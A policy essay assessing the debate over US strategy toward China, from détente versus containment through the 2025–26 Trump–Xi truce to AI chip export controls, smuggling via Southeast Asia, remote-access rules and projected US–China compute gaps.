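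Pottinger and Gallagher did not print the Mandarin, but if they are right, Heer is wrong to suggest that the translation was garbled. His other point still holds, because a recording cannot show whether a leader saying goodbye to an ally was announcing a strategy. China's conduct is better evidence for their case. They quote Blinken saying in April 2024 that China was "overwhelmingly the number one supplier" of Russia's war machine, which is hard to reconcile with Heer's view that Beijing's overriding aim has been a stable world in which to deal with its problems at home.

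Heer concludes that China is interested in peaceful coexistence and that détente could therefore work. Ferguson's argument doesn't depend on China wanting coexistence. Kissinger assumed the Soviets were hostile but thought that two nuclear powers had to coexist, so a reader could accept everything Pottinger and Gallagher say about Xi and still favour détente.

### Colby's third position

Elbridge Colby, who had worked on defence strategy in Trump's Pentagon and later returned as its head of policy, disagreed with both camps when he debated Pottinger at the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he called Biden's détente "dangerous" but doubted that the United States could win a complete victory. He preferred the more modest aim of keeping China from dominating the world, using methods like those that contained the Soviet Union. Ferguson describes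 Colby's plan as a "strategy of denial", meaning a military strong enough to convince Beijing that it could not change Taiwan's status by force. This amounts to a form of détente in which the United States would arm heavily and then live with a communist China.

Pottinger wants more for ideological reasons. He told the same audience that American strategy had worked by undermining the sources of Soviet aggression, which he traces to the communist system. Colby answered that victory is never final and, like Doshi, pointed to Putin, whom he called "actually worse than what we faced certainly under Mikhail Gorbachev". That comparison is too easy, because Gorbachev was the least threatening Soviet leader. Still, Putin has invaded his neighbours even though Russia is no longer communist.

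The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy, published while Colby was head of policy, takes a position much like his. In *Slouching Toward Beijing*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, Dustin Walker notes that the Pentagon still stresses deterrence along the chain of islands off China's coast, but he criticises it for attacking "strawman policies" that would seek to "dominate", "strangle" or "humiliate" China.

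### Is China's economy like the Soviet Union's?

Doshi rejects the Cold War model mainly because China is economically stronger than the Soviet Union was. He wrote that China is the first American competitor in a century to surpass 60% of US GDP. Pottinger and Gallagher replied that the CIA had put the Soviet economy at 57% of America's in the 1970s, not far below their figure of 65% for China.

Both statements can be true, because 57% is below 60%. But the two percentages in the reply measure different things. The ruble had no meaningful market exchange rate, so the CIA had to compare the Soviet and American economies by valuing their goods at common prices. By that measure, the Soviet economy was a little over half the size of America's. The 65% for China comes from converting yuan into dollars at the market rate, which makes China's economy look smaller because many things are cheaper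 there. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, points out in *Détente 2.0* that China's economy is already larger than America's when adjusted for prices. He adds that China accounts for roughly 30% of world manufacturing and the United States for only 15%.

Pottinger and Gallagher also say that Americans overestimated the Soviet economy and are almost certainly overestimating China's. They may be right, but if the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA thought, China is even more formidable by comparison, which weakens their argument.

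The ratios also leave out trade. By the Census Bureau's count, the United States and China traded about $575 billion in goods in 2023, roughly 2% of US GDP. American trade with the Soviet Union in 1979 was about $4.5 billion, less than 0.2% of GDP. A break with China would therefore cost Americans far more than the Cold War break with Moscow did.

Fareed Zakaria attacked the essay partly on these grounds in *The dangerous new call for regime change in Beijing*, a Washington Post column of May 2024. As Pottinger and Gallagher summarised him, he thought China's economy was too big and too integrated with the world's for a policy like Reagan's, and that American allies would rather placate Beijing than confront it. The two replied in the Post with *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024). They conceded that trade with China was "vastly greater" than trade with the Soviet Union had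 ever been, but said the Soviets had traded more with other countries than people remember. They also compared China's mix of private ownership and party control to the economy of Nazi Germany, which they said should not have deterred other countries from a firm policy either.

Pottinger and Gallagher recalled that West Germany had frustrated Reagan by buying more Soviet energy, but said that European allies followed Washington's lead in the end. This example is doubtful because Western Europe's dependence on Soviet energy outlasted Reagan's presidency. Ferguson recalls Kissinger warning at the time that a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union would expose Western Europe to political manipulation, and he calls the warning prescient.

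The most important claim in their reply is that China's need for Western markets gives the democracies leverage. Trump tried to use that leverage in 2025. According to McFaul, Xi responded to new American tariffs by threatening to disrupt supplies of critical minerals, and Trump backed off. This makes Zakaria's objection look stronger. But Pottinger and Gallagher had also warned that failing to reduce American dependence would be harmful, and the tariffs they proposed would have risen gradually. The episode gives Americans good reason to become less dependent on China and to avoid starting a fight until they have.

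### The Trump-Xi thaw

In Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that took effect in November. The United States reduced its tariffs. China promised to restore access to rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, to buy 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year, and to crack down on exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), by David Sacks, a fellow in Asia studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, lists these terms.

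Three summits followed in 2026. In Beijing in May, Trump accepted Xi's formula of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Walker thinks this was a mistake, because China can now call any new American measure a breach. In Washington in September, the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They made no breakthrough on Taiwan, Ukraine or trade. In Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and Trump and Xi met Putin together for the first time.

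China has kept only some of its promises. The Reuters report *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) found that China was on track to buy the promised soybeans in 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said that China had learned not to fulfil its promises all at once: "They'll do it step by step." Kissinger's linkage worked on the same principle, but here Beijing hands out the rewards.

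Supporters and opponents of the thaw both call it détente. Before the May summit, Ferguson wrote in The Free Press that it was odd for détente to return under Trump, after Reagan had risen by attacking it. McFaul defended the policy with reservations. He thought the United States was temporarily weak, partly because the war with Iran that Trump began in February 2026 had used up weapons needed in Asia, and he borrowed Ferguson's argument about buying time. He wanted a "boring summit" with no concessions on Taiwan or technology. Olsen (2026), in *Trump and Xi size each other up*, argued from the right that delay benefits the United States for now.

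Walker demanded "a win—not a truce", and complained that Washington was again putting off competitive measures to protect the next meeting. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* warns that Trump's policy was leaning further towards accommodation with Beijing than Nixon's détente had with Moscow. Trump has been readier than Biden to play down an affront. In November a reporter asked him about alleged contacts between China's spy agency and the former head of a company that bought many advanced American chips. "China speaks to everybody," he replied, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s China policy satisfies neither hawks nor doves* (2026). "That doesn't make them bad."

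So far the thaw looks much as Pottinger and Gallagher would have predicted, with warm meetings, little Chinese cooperation and a more confident Xi. But it is a poor test of their case against Biden. Biden worked closely with allies, while Trump has put tariffs on them and threatened some of them. Trump also began talking after losing a contest over tariffs and minerals, whereas Pottinger and Gallagher have always said Washington should negotiate from strength. He also hasn't given Beijing a consistent policy to respond to. According to Nayan Seth (2026), in *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?*, Trump's own government kept up the restrictions he talked of relaxing. Tighter chip rules took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and that same week a senator introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status, a step Pottinger and Gallagher had proposed.

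Ferguson's side cannot claim success yet either. The two countries have avoided war, but the truce is only thirteen months old. The benefits he credits to the détente of the 1970s took a decade or more to appear. Both governments say they want stability, and both are using it to prepare for further competition. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes China as intent on strengthening its long-term position. The truce will have been worthwhile if the United States uses it to find other sources of rare earths, replace the missiles it fired at Iran and arm Taiwan. By late September, a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan was still waiting for approval, and Trump had called such sales a "very good negotiating chip".

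## What did the essay propose on technology, and how have chip controls fared since?

In the introduction to their Foreign Affairs essay, Pottinger and Gallagher call for "severing China's access to Western technology". The measures they then propose are narrower. They would halt the flow of American money and technology to Chinese companies that support the military build-up or the state's surveillance system, and "reduce the flow of critical technology" to China more generally. These measures would leave most trade in ordinary electronics and software alone.

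### The proposals of 2024

Pottinger and Gallagher wanted the Commerce Department to use its controls on advanced chips as a model for export bans in other fields where American companies are strong, such as quantum computing and biotechnology. They wanted to widen Biden's August 2023 order on American investment in China to cover hypersonic weapons, space systems and new biotechnologies. They also wanted to stop American financial firms from selling mutual funds and exchange-traded funds that hold shares in blacklisted Chinese companies, which American suppliers needed a license to sell to.

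The chip controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They cover advanced computing chips, computers that contain those chips, and some of the equipment for making semiconductors. They also restrict certain activities of "U.S. persons", which covers American citizens, residents and companies. The controls affect which chips and computers China can buy and, by limiting its access to equipment and American expertise, which ones it can make for itself. For the most advanced chips, officials reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial, which means they refused them unless the exporter gave a strong reason to approve them.

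This approach suits chips because a few companies, nearly all of them American or allied, supply things that China cannot easily replace. Pottinger and Gallagher did not say what the equivalent would be in biotechnology, where much of the valuable knowledge is in published papers and researchers' heads. They also wrote as if issuing the rules were the main task. The essay does not discuss smuggling or remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in another country's data centre. Those two practices have caused most of the trouble with chip controls since 2024.

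In the exchange by Doshi and colleagues, Doshi replied that the Biden administration had already taken many of these steps. He listed the tighter chip controls, the investment screening, the TikTok law, a ban on transferring Americans' personal data to China, and an investigation into the security risks of Chinese electric vehicles. He added that Biden had put more Chinese companies on export control lists than Trump had. The two sides so far agreed on the direction of policy, but Doshi's list includes no controls on quantum computing or biotechnology, and he did not say whether he wanted any.

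### How the case became one about AI

"No Substitute for Victory" mentions artificial intelligence once. Pottinger and Gallagher list a new dialogue with Beijing on the responsible use of AI among the results of Biden's diplomacy, but dismiss it in a parenthesis because China was already using AI to spread fake images and propaganda. They praise the October 2022 controls for slowing China's plans to dominate chip manufacturing, but don't discuss what the chips would be used for.

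Gallagher had already taken a harder line on particular companies than the essay did. At the end of August 2023, the Chinese firm Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. In early September, Gallagher called for an end to all American technology exports to both companies. Pottinger made the later argument about AI in 2026, in testimony that Gallagher had no part in.

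On 14 January 2026, Pottinger asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to stop Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, from selling its H200 chip to China (Pottinger 2026, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*). He said that AI leadership depends on engineers, data, electricity, good applications and compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. China was doing well at most of these, he said, but not at compute. He called its lack of advanced chips, and its inability to make them in quantity, the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States, and argued that selling it H200s would supply what it lacked. He expected the chips to help China's armed forces with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare and autonomous drones, and to help its companies take business from American ones.

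Much of his evidence came from China. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and in December Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry. Leading Chinese AI scientists met at Tsinghua University four days before the hearing. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, said that "the main bottleneck is production capacity". These scientists knew their own computing resources better than any outsider, and they agreed with one another, though they had some reason to stress the shortage because their employers wanted more chips.

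Pottinger's most striking figure came from Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy. McGuire estimated from Huawei's product plans that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The estimate compares individual chips, not each country's total compute. A country with weaker chips can use more of them if it has the factories to make them and the electricity to run them. Pottinger said China had plenty of electricity, so the figure supports his case only if China also fails to make enough chips, which McGuire thought was happening.

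### The H200 rule

Pottinger lost this argument, at least at first. The day after he testified, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power, below 21,000 and move data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

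Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users. A company's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments of that chip to customers in the United States.

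The administration reasoned that these limits would keep the United States ahead in both the quality and the supply of chips. The volume cap guarantees that Americans receive at least twice as many of any chip as China does, and they can buy newer models that the rule does not cover. But the cap still lets China buy large numbers of a chip that has sold well in the United States. Pottinger called the conditions "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough" and asked Congress to reverse the policy.

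A week later the committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill by its chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The bill has not ended the H200 policy. On 2 December 2026, *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, still treated withdrawal of the licenses as a possibility.

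### Would sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards making its own chips and waste an opportunity to keep it dependent on American ones. On this view, a ban on Nvidia gives Huawei a protected market of Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips. Huawei can spend the revenue on better designs and learn from its customers' complaints. Chinese engineers also rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, which gives them less reason to return to Nvidia's. If Nvidia can sell a chip somewhat behind its best, it takes revenue that would have gone to Huawei, and Washington can still cut off supplies in a crisis, when doing so would hurt China most.

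Pottinger answered that Beijing would never allow the dependence to form. He quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who had said six days earlier that "the purpose of importing [technology] is to catch up better". Pottinger argued that Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips to stay competitive while Beijing kept paying to develop replacements. He said China had already spent at least four times as much on its chip industry as Congress provided in the CHIPS Act of 2022, and was unlikely to abandon that investment. His multiple is somewhat inflated because it appears to include $70 billion that Beijing had only just set aside. The $145 billion he gives for the years since 2014 is closer to three times what Congress provided. Either sum is more than a government would spend if it intended to keep buying from Nvidia.

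Wei's statement also weakens Huang's case because, if China is determined to make its own chips whatever Washington does, export controls are not the reason. Rhodium Group likewise describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to encourage self-reliance, even when Washington was willing to license them. American companies cannot make China dependent on their chips if Beijing discourages buying them. But the H200 rule may also have done less harm than Pottinger feared, since chips that China declines to buy do not strengthen its army.

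Huang's argument holds up only as a point about how quickly Huawei can improve. Beijing can order companies to use Chinese chips, but it cannot make good ones by decree. A larger domestic market should help Huawei improve, though how much depends on whether a shortage of customers or of manufacturing capacity is holding it back. Yao's remark at Tsinghua suggests it is manufacturing capacity. If he is right, more orders would do little for Huawei until it could fill them.

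### Megaspeed and the trade through Southeast Asia

While Washington debated which chips to license, restricted chips were reaching China without licenses. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there this way. The three and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip industry, base part of their case on customs records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first country it was shipped to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in Chinese statistics as Taiwanese.

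Some of those servers are ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. They estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The customs records are good evidence that expensive AI hardware reaches China through third countries, but weaker evidence for the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which also rests on the firm's private data.

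The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), the New York Times reported in November 2026 that the Justice Department was criminally investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. Leaks that month also revealed that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and had put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed it to act.

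Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board, which brought him back on 23 November, according to Occhino's *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (2026). On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to sell them anything covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but it did not find that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

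Jensen Huang has denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He also stated his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no American law, according to Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked why the government had let him. Scott also said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", which is close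 to how Pottinger and Gallagher had described the whole contest with China.

### The rule on rented chips

Pottinger had asked Congress in January to close the loopholes that let China "make, buy, or rent" computing power. The administration issued a rule on renting ten months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Departments rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, and Rhodium Group calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup".

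The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which the government filed on 16 November and which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies that have headquarters in China or whose parent companies do. Compute is significant if its total processing performance is above 12 million, whether in one data centre or across several that share work. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling in the January rule. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

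The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Companies reacted to the rule before anyone could test it in practice. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants.

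Some gaps remain. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They expect further legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government clearer authority over rented chips, and the MATCH Act, which aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Pottinger had also asked for this alignment, because Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell and service machines in China that American firms could not.

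### What looser and stricter controls would achieve

Rhodium Group estimated how American and Chinese compute would compare under two policies. In the first, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licenses. The table gives all the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

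| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, deal-making | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

McGuire's 17 compares single chips and is unrelated to the 17 in this table. Strict enforcement doubles the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, China's own factories matter more than American policy. Under strict controls, Chinese firms have about 6% as much compute as the United States if those factories do badly, and 20% if they do well.

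Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls make China's chip industry grow fast and looser ones keep it slow. On Rhodium Group's estimates, the United States would then have 5 times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, but strict controls would have given it a much larger lead in 2027. If he is only partly right, strict controls would also leave it further ahead in 2030. On these estimates, looser controls never give the United States a larger lead in compute. Supporters of sales therefore have to rely on benefits that the estimates leave out, such as Nvidia's revenue, a smaller risk of Chinese retaliation and the leverage that dependence might bring.

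The case for strict controls is strongest in the next few years. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for CSIS, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted controls with sustained domestic investment. Rhodium Group's fast-growth figures support his conclusion. Rhodium also expects Trump to follow neither policy consistently, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House.

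### Slowing down at home

The value of a lead in 2027 depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. AI companies already use their models to write code and improve how chips run. Rhodium Group writes that models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but may be getting close. If the first country to reach that point pulled decisively ahead, a large lead in 2027 would matter more than a smaller one in 2030. Huang and others think recursive self-improvement will be one more step in the normal development of AI. If they are right, there is less reason to hurry.

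Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and many supporters of strict controls connect this to safety. They think self-improving AI could be dangerous enough that companies should slow down as they approach it. But the United States would be reluctant to slow down if China could overtake it. They argue that the United States can slow its own development only if it also slows China's. This gives people who worry about AI itself a reason to support the controls that Pottinger wants in order to win the competition with China.

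The argument assumes that the two governments cannot agree to slow down together. They have arranged talks on AI, but nothing suggests that a binding limit is near, and strict controls might make Beijing less willing to accept one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls. Having several times as much compute has therefore given American companies a lead of months, which a pause of the same length would use up unless Chinese companies slowed down too.
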